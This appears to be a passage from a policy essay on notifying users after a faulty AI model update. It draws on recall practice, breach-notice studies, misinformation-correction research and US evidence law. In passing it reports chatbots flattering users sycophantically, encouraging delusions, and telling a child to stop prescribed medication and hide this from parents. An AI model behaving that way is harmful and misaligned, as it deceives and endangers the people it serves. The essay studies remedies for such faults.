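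The email gave recipients little information. It said that they had followed "one of these accounts" or retweeted or liked their content, and that the message was "purely for your own information purposes", as quoted by The Washington Times (2018). Twitter didn't specify which accounts, and it had already removed their posts, so recipients couldn't go back and reconsider what they had read. Naming culprits early is risky, however. Twitter initially misidentified 228 accounts as Russian and later associated them with Venezuela.

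Facebook chose a self-check page. Its *Continuing Transparency on Russian Activity* (2017) promised a tool that would show people which of the agency's Facebook pages or Instagram accounts they had liked or followed between January 2015 and August 2017, a detail that Twitter's email lacked. But Facebook put the tool online without an announcement on 22 December, the Friday before Christmas, at the top of a Help Center page, and journalists could find no other promotion of it (Nextgov's *Facebook’s Holiday Gift is a Tool to Check Your Engagement* (2017)).

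The page also left out everyone who had seen the posts without following or liking anything. Facebook estimated that up to 126 million people could have received the posts on its own platform and 20 million on Instagram. Its general counsel, Colin Stretch, told senators he wasn't sure the company could identify these people, because the estimates came from modelling, not a count (CGTN's *Facebook pressed to notify users who saw Russian posts*). He told a House committee that individual notice was "much, much more challenging" than public posts (Just Security's *Members of Congress Ask Facebook to Notify Users Exposed to Russian Propaganda*).

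An AI company that has kept its logs can't use that excuse, because it has a record of each answer and the account that received it. It can also both email people, as Twitter did, and show them the exact conversations when they log in, which would improve on what Facebook offered.

### Recipients whom a notice could hurt

Standard wording could harm someone whose delusion the model encouraged. The Attorneys General quote a chatbot that wrote, "They are killing me, it hurts". A user who believed this might read "we have removed the faulty version" as an admission that the company had killed the chatbot.

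Courses in mental health first aid generally teach people neither to argue with a delusion nor to go along with it, and to respond to the person's distress instead. This advice is meant for conversations and doesn't settle how a company should write to a stranger, but it does count against a letter that rebuts the user's false beliefs one by one. It also counts against having the chatbot deliver the notice in its familiar voice, which could seem to confirm a user's belief that it is a person with secrets. Both approaches did well in the experiments on conspiracy theories and health myths, but it isn't safe to apply those results to someone in a psychotic episode.

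A more careful message would describe the fault without diagnosing the reader: "From 3 to 8 March, a fault made Larkwell agree with people too readily. If anything it told you has been worrying you or keeping you awake, it may help to talk to a doctor or someone you trust." It should also offer a call with trained staff. Before sending it, the company should have it reviewed by psychiatrists and people who have been through such an episode. Support groups such as the Human Line Project, which was set up for people harmed by chatbot conversations, could help to find people with that experience.

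The main difficulty with children is whether to tell the parents. The attorneys general describe a chatbot that told a child's account to stop taking prescribed mental health medication and explained how to hide this from the parents. A notice sent only to that child could easily go unread, and the parents are best able to act on it. But if a teenager has asked about their sexuality or violence at home, a letter to the parents could put the teenager in danger. A reasonable rule is to tell a parent when the faulty advice threatens the child's physical health, unless the conversation suggests that the parent is a threat. In that case, the company should contact child protection services. If the advice doesn't threaten the child's physical health, the company can write to the child in simple language and include a helpline.

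The attorneys general ask companies to publish a protocol for when they will report conversations about self-harm, violence or illegal drugs to parents, clinicians or the police. Companies should agree on this protocol before a fault occurs, because a team rushing to send a notice is in a poor position to decide when to break a teenager's confidence. They also can't rely on the age listed on an account. In their letter, the attorneys general cite a survey in which 39% of parents of children aged five to eight said their child had used AI, and some of those children were probably using an adult's account.

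Before a mailing, the company should check complaints, lawsuits and news reports for users who have died, take them off the mailing list, and contact their families separately. Otherwise, a family could learn of the fault from an automated email asking their dead son to review his conversations.

The legal duty of candour in English healthcare is a useful standard for this. It requires a provider to tell a patient in person about a serious safety incident, apologise, explain what it knows and what it will investigate, and follow up in writing. If the patient has died, or is a child too young to make the decision, the provider tells whoever is lawfully acting for them. An AI company has no such duty and usually can't visit, but a named senior person can still telephone or write, and offer to talk again once the family has had time to think.

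That person should say whether the faulty version answered the user's questions, and admit that the company may never know whether the answers contributed to the death. The family may ask to read the conversations. They have a strong interest in understanding what happened, but the user may have confided things to the chatbot because no relative would see them. The company should preserve the records and find out who has legal authority over the account before it releases anything.

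## Checking that the notice worked and putting things right

Sending a notice doesn't guarantee that anyone reads or acts on it. Under the FDA's rules for recalls of food, drugs and medical devices, a company plans effectiveness checks. It contacts its consignees, the businesses and people it supplied, and asks whether they got the notice and followed its instructions. FindLaw's *Recall strategy* reproduces the five levels of checking. At level A the company contacts every consignee, at B more than 10% but not all, at C 10%, at D 2%, and at E none.

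The company also sends the FDA regular status reports. According to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, these must give separate figures for consignees notified, those who responded, those who didn't, and products returned or corrected. The FDA's *Monitoring and Auditing Recall Effectiveness* acknowledges that a firm may be unable to check a recall that extends to consumers.

An AI company can see who opened a message in the app or went back to a flagged conversation, but it has to ask whether somebody threw away a note with the wrong dose on it. For a fault as dangerous as the doubled painkiller dose, level A, which means checking with every recipient, would be appropriate, and a follow-up message with a one-tap reply would take little effort. For milder faults a random sample is enough. If 400 recipients answer and 30% say they checked their dose, the true share is probably between 25%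 and 35%. However, people who acted are more likely to reply, so staff should also telephone some of those who didn't.

The company can also send two versions of a notice to randomly chosen halves of the list and compare the responses. It shouldn't hold back a warning about a dangerous dose just to create a comparison group.

### How many people respond to a recall

Direct notice seems to work far better than public notice. Registria (2018), a company that sells product registration services, cites figures from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission for 2013 to 2016. Companies repaired, replaced or refunded 6% of recalled products when a press release was the only notice, and 50% when they contacted buyers by post, phone or email.

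Registria has a stake in that comparison, and the two groups of recalls probably differed in other ways. A company is more likely to know who bought its expensive products, and people are more likely to return them. But that is unlikely to explain all of an eightfold difference.

Higher figures for recall correction often include products that never reached a consumer. CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (2018) gives an overall correction rate of 65% for 865 closed cases, but that includes corrections by manufacturers, distributors and shops. An OECD workshop report from the same period describes consumer response to recalls as generally low in most jurisdictions.

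Car recalls do better. Congress's audit office, GAO, cites a federal figure that 69% of the passenger vehicles recalled in 2018 had been repaired by the time of a 2021 report. Digital Dealer's *Recalls Were Up in 2025, but So Were Completed Repairs* (2026), which draws on a recall-services firm's data, puts the long-term ceiling at 75% to 87%. Carmakers can find owners through vehicle registrations, the repair is free, and there is plenty of time to do it. *2025 annual recall completion rates* (2025), from the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, follows each recall for eight quarters, and repairs continue after that. Most people who act on a chatbot's advice will do so long before two years have passed.

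The earlier painkiller example used an assumed response rate of 30% among affected recipients, between the two rates for consumer products. If only 6% acted on the notice, the benefit would still be 0.02 × 0.06 × $5,000 = $6 per notice, against a cost of $1. When few people respond to a notice about a serious danger, it is therefore usually better to improve the notice than to drop it.

Correction rates can also make a notice look less useful than it was. In a report to Congress on 32 recalls, the CPSC found that about a quarter of the people thought to be using the products had contacted the company. It pointed out that others may have heard about the danger and kept using the product, sometimes more carefully. Similarly, a notice about a chatbot has given someone what they needed if they read it, find that their dose was right and do nothing more.

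### Whether breach notices reduce harm

The best-known evidence on notices about information comes from data breaches. US states adopted breach-notification laws in different years, so in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) could compare how identity theft rates changed in states with and without a law. They used identity theft reports made to the FTC between 2002 and 2009 and controlled for lasting differences between states and for national trends. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average.

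The effect is modest, and the method has weaknesses. Many victims never learn how a thief got their details, and a law that makes people more alert may lead them to report more thefts, which would hide some of the benefit. Bisogni and Asghari (2020) also found that the laws slightly reduced identity theft, using data from 2005 to 2017.

Neither result shows that letters work because people act on them, since companies may instead have improved their security to avoid having to send any. The same incentive would help with AI, because a developer that expected to write to every user after a bad update would have more reason to listen to testers who thought the model seemed slightly off.

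People who receive a notice seem more willing to accept a service the company has arranged than to take a step they must organise themselves. In a 2016 RAND report based on a survey of 2,038 US adults, 26% remembered getting a breach notice in the previous year, and 62% of those offered free credit monitoring said they had accepted it. The true acceptance rate was probably lower, because people who ignored a letter are less likely to remember it. A 2021 survey by the Identity Theft Resource Center found that 16% of people who received a notice did nothing, and only 3% froze their credit. In the RAND survey, only 11% had stopped dealing with the company, which should reassure a developer worried about losing customers.

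The evidence for notice fatigue is strongest in medicine, where software interrupts doctors with warnings all day. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that doctors became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder during the same patient visit, and less likely to accept reminders when more of them were repeats. A user who gets one or two safety notices a year is in a very different position, but the finding about repeats is a good reason not to resend a notice unchanged.

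### Whether a correction undoes a false belief

A person can read a notice, believe it and still be influenced by the original answer. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) demonstrated this in two experiments with 204 school and university students. The students tried to distinguish real suicide notes from fake ones and were told that they had done well or badly. The experimenters then explained that the scores were invented. The students accepted this, but those who had received good scores still rated their own ability more highly than those who had received bad ones. Observers who had watched both the test and the explanation also still rated the students with good scores as more able.

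The experimenters did generally correct the students' views of themselves when they told them that the scores were false and also described how first impressions outlast the evidence for them.

*Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) examines why such beliefs survive. Students read about two invented firefighters, one successful and one not. In some versions the successful one took risks, and in others he was cautious. Each student wrote an explanation of the pattern, and most were then told that the information was made up. The students later estimated how much more often good firefighters choose the risky option than bad ones. Among students who weren't told, the average estimates for the two versions were 66 percentage points apart. Among those who were, the gap was still 37 points, more than half as large. The researchers suggest that once people have worked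 out why something is true, their explanation no longer depends on the evidence that prompted it.

Later research is more encouraging about factual claims. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, combined 65 studies and found that corrections had a moderate effect on belief (r = 0.35). The effect was 0.48 for misinformation constructed by researchers but only 0.14 for real-world misinformation. Rebuttals worked better than forewarnings (0.38 against 0.16), which supports sending a notice after a fault rather than relying on a standing warning.

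Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, found that corrections usually don't remove all of the misinformation's influence. Corrections work less well after a delay or when people have seen the false claim several times, and better when they come from the source of the claim. These findings are a good reason to send the notice promptly and in the company's own name.

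A recent dispute shows how a summary figure can mislead. A 2023 analysis found that attempts to debunk false claims about science had an average effect close to zero, and other researchers cited it as evidence that corrections fail. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that the average combined two different things, the fall in belief after a correction and the false belief that remained. An average of zero means that the two were equal, so the corrections could still have been useful. Chan and Albarracin (2025), who did the original analysis, defended their method but put the effect of corrections alone at 0.39 standard deviations. If beliefs follow a bell curve, about 65% of people who don't get such a correction believe the claim more strongly than the average person who does. Chan and Albarracin also found signs that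 researchers tend not to publish studies in which corrections failed, so the true effect may be smaller.

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test of a short written notice. In the second of two experiments, people read an article by ChatGPT that defended trickle-down economics with invented experts and statistics. A 77-word correction afterwards reduced the article's influence by 0.36 standard deviations but didn't remove it. The influence was undetectable only when people had also read a passage beforehand about how AI can mislead. In the first experiment, ChatGPT's own disclaimer that it can make mistakes had no effect. As in the conspiracy experiments, people saw the correction within minutes of the original claims.

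Companies should use most of the space in a notice to explain what was wrong with the advice. According to the American Psychological Association's statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, debunking works best when it explains in detail why the claim is false. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, found no evidence that explaining how a false claim arose, whether by accident or through deceit, makes a correction more effective. A notice about a wrong dose should therefore give the correct maximum dose and explain the danger of exceeding it.

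### What this means for a notice about sycophancy

Flattery is more like the false test scores in the 1975 study than like a wrong dose. It changes what people think of themselves, and users often supply the reasons for their own conclusions during the conversation. They could still believe those reasons after reading a notice that says only that the model was too agreeable.

Correcting the false statements in a conversation wouldn't be enough. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracies by 5 to 12 points even in the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate, because it could mislead people by choosing facts that supported only one side. A sycophantic model can mislead people the same way by mentioning only a plan's strengths.

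Stronger wording may not help. The most severe banner that Ibrahim and colleagues tested also said that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being, but it affected users' judgement no more than the others did. None of the banners made people feel less understood by the chatbot, and the researchers suggest that feeling understood may be what influences them. They told participants about the flattery after measuring their views, so the experiment doesn't show whether finding out afterwards would have changed anyone's mind.

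The 1975 result suggests including a sentence about how beliefs persist. It would also help to give readers something to do. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) found that asking people to consider the opposite conclusion reduced their bias more than asking them to be fair. For Larkwell, the invented chatbot in the previous section, the notice might read:

> From 3 to 8 March, Larkwell agreed with people too readily. You may still feel just as sure of what you decided after learning this, because the reasons it gave you can still seem convincing. Your decision may still be a good one, but before you act on it, it could help to write down the best case against it or ask someone who is willing to disagree with you.

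The last sentence is there because a notice can itself do harm. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some ChatGPT users who realised their confidence came from flattery lost motivation and began to doubt their work. Nobody appears to have tested a notice like this one, so a company should send it to a small group first and ask them a few weeks later whether they reconsidered anything.

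Having the chatbot deliver the correction might work for some people. Sen and Lee found that users who felt closer to their chatbot changed their beliefs more when it corrected itself, but closeness made no difference when the correction came from elsewhere. For people in a mental health crisis, the risks described in the previous section still outweigh that benefit.

### Whether admitting a fault brings lawsuits

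Hospitals used to give the same reason for silence that company lawyers give now. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and investigating them. It offered compensation when its review found the care unreasonable, and defended care it considered sound.

Kachalia and colleagues (2010) compared the periods before and after the full programme began. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. The typical claim took 0.95 years to resolve, down from 1.36, and average monthly liability costs fell by about 59%. The study had no comparison hospital, and malpractice claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan during part of that time, so we can't attribute the whole decline to the programme. A later study of four Massachusetts hospitals with similar programmes did use comparison hospitals.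 Claims or legal costs improved at some of the four and didn't get worse at any.

Other research suggests that disclosure can lead to more lawsuits. Studdert and colleagues (2007) modelled routine disclosure of injuries by hospitals and concluded that it would very probably increase litigation. Most patients injured by negligence never sue, often because they don't know about the negligence. If disclosure led even a small share of them to sue, they could outnumber the patients whom an apology dissuades from suing. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) studied state laws that keep doctors' apologies out of court. Doctors who don't perform surgery faced more lawsuits and higher payments after these laws passed, perhaps because apologies alerted patients to errors they would otherwise have missed.

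These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Michigan investigated and paid as well as apologising, while the apology laws encouraged doctors to say sorry without requiring anyone to offer money.

AI companies have more reason than hospitals to expect new claims, because a surgical patient usually knows that something has gone wrong, while a chatbot user may never suspect the advice. A notice to 9,000 people also gives lawyers a group for a class action. The fear of lawsuits is reasonable but a poor argument for silence, because many of the extra claims would come from people the fault had harmed, and a company that says nothing saves money at their expense.

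### How far US evidence rules protect a company

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence prevents a plaintiff from using a later repair or warning to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. It exists so that people won't leave a danger in place for fear that fixing it will be taken as an admission of fault. A court may still admit the evidence for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company denies that it was.

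The protection has large gaps for an AI company. One is that it covers only measures taken after the injury. Suppose a model gives a user the wrong dose on Monday, the company restores the old version on Wednesday, and the user takes the tablets on Friday. The user can argue that the repair came before the injury, so the jury may hear about it. A company that repairs its model without telling users therefore risks having the repair used against it by people it could have warned in time.

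The rule also protects a corrective measure more clearly than the facts behind it. Courts have often admitted evidence from investigations carried out after an accident, and they disagree about whether to admit recall letters. A statement in a notice that 1 in 50 answers was wrong might therefore reach a jury. Plaintiffs can usually demand the company's internal records whether or not it sends a notice.

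State courts have their own rules. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that the state's rule against using later safety measures as proof of fault does not apply to strict product liability claims. This matters because many of the lawsuits against OpenAI are in California.

Two other federal rules help with remedies. Rule 408 generally keeps offers to settle a disputed claim from being used to prove liability, and Rule 409 does the same for offers to pay medical expenses. A company can therefore offer to pay for a doctor's appointment without the offer counting as proof of fault, but Rule 409 does not cover admissions made alongside the offer, so anything the company writes about the cause may be used. Legislators could close part of the gap by barring plaintiffs from using a promptly sent safety notice to prove fault, while still letting them prove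 the same facts from the company's logs.

### What a company may owe besides a notice

A corrected answer is the closest equivalent, for bad advice, to the repair offered in a product recall. If the question has a reliable reference answer, the company should have a specialist check the correction, then show it beside the original. For a question without one, such as whether to leave a job, the company can offer a new conversation designed to examine both sides. It should test that conversation first, because the repaired model may still be fairly sycophantic.

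A refund is seldom worth much, since nine days of a $20 monthly subscription come to $6. Paying to have the advice checked would often be more useful, for example by covering a medical appointment or an hour with a lawyer. US carmakers do something similar when they reimburse owners who paid for a repair before the recall. For people whose delusions or self-harm the model encouraged, support means access to trained staff and help finding local care, continuing beyond the week the notice goes out.

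Compensation for larger losses raises the problem of causation. In the earlier example about quitting a job, there was at most a 29% chance (20 in 70) that the fault had changed any one person's advice. An ordinary negligence claim requires a probability above 50%, so all 70 people would lose in court, although the fault had changed the advice of about 20 of them. Some US states deal with a similar problem in medicine by awarding damages in proportion to the lost chance of recovery. On that basis, someone who lost $7,000 after quitting would receive up to

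*20/70 × $7,000 = $2,000*

The company would pay roughly the right total, but the people harmed by the fault would get too little, and the others would get money for losses the fault didn't cause. That seems better than paying nobody, at least in a voluntary scheme where people can refuse the offer and sue.

Nobody should have to give up legal rights to get a corrected answer or a safety check. In 2017, after a large data breach, Equifax offered free credit monitoring under terms that seemed to stop people from suing. It removed the clause after a public outcry, but by then some people had good reason to distrust the offer. It is fair to ask for a release of claims in exchange for substantial compensation, as long as the person has time to get advice.

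### Measures a company could publish

The CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness* defines success as reducing the hazard, notifying consumers and encouraging them to act. But the CPSC relied on the correction rate alone, and GAO criticised this, saying the measure may be too narrow for judging a recall. An AI company could publish at least four figures for each fault.

| Measure | Calculation | How it can mislead |
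|---|---|---|
| Share reached | Affected people who opened the notice ÷ all affected people | The company counts emails sent, or leaves out people it couldn't identify |
| Share who acted | Affected people who checked or changed something ÷ all affected people | The company counts only those who answered a survey |
| Mistaken notices | Notices to unaffected people ÷ all notices | The company looks only at complaints |
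| Days to notice | Days from discovery until half, and then 90%, of notices have gone out | The company dates discovery from the end of its investigation |

The choice of denominator makes a large difference to the reported results. In the earlier invented case, a fault affected 10,000 people, and the search led to 9,000 correct notices and 990 mistaken ones. Suppose 6,300 of the affected recipients opened the notice and 1,890 of those acted. The company could truthfully announce that 30% of the affected people who opened the notice acted, although only 63% of all those affected opened it and only 19% acted. About 10% of the notices went to the wrong people.

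The company should also publish how many days the fault went undiscovered, because a fast notice can follow a very slow investigation. In the case of the false tip to the Philadelphia police, discovery took 72 of the 81 days.

Voluntary figures will probably be incomplete, since even firms required to send the CPSC monthly progress reports often didn't. For recalls that closed between February 2016 and May 2020, GAO found that only 61% of firms submitted their reports more than three-quarters of the time. A sworn count like the one the FTC required from Workado would help, as would an outside auditor who could see the mailing list and call a random sample of recipients.
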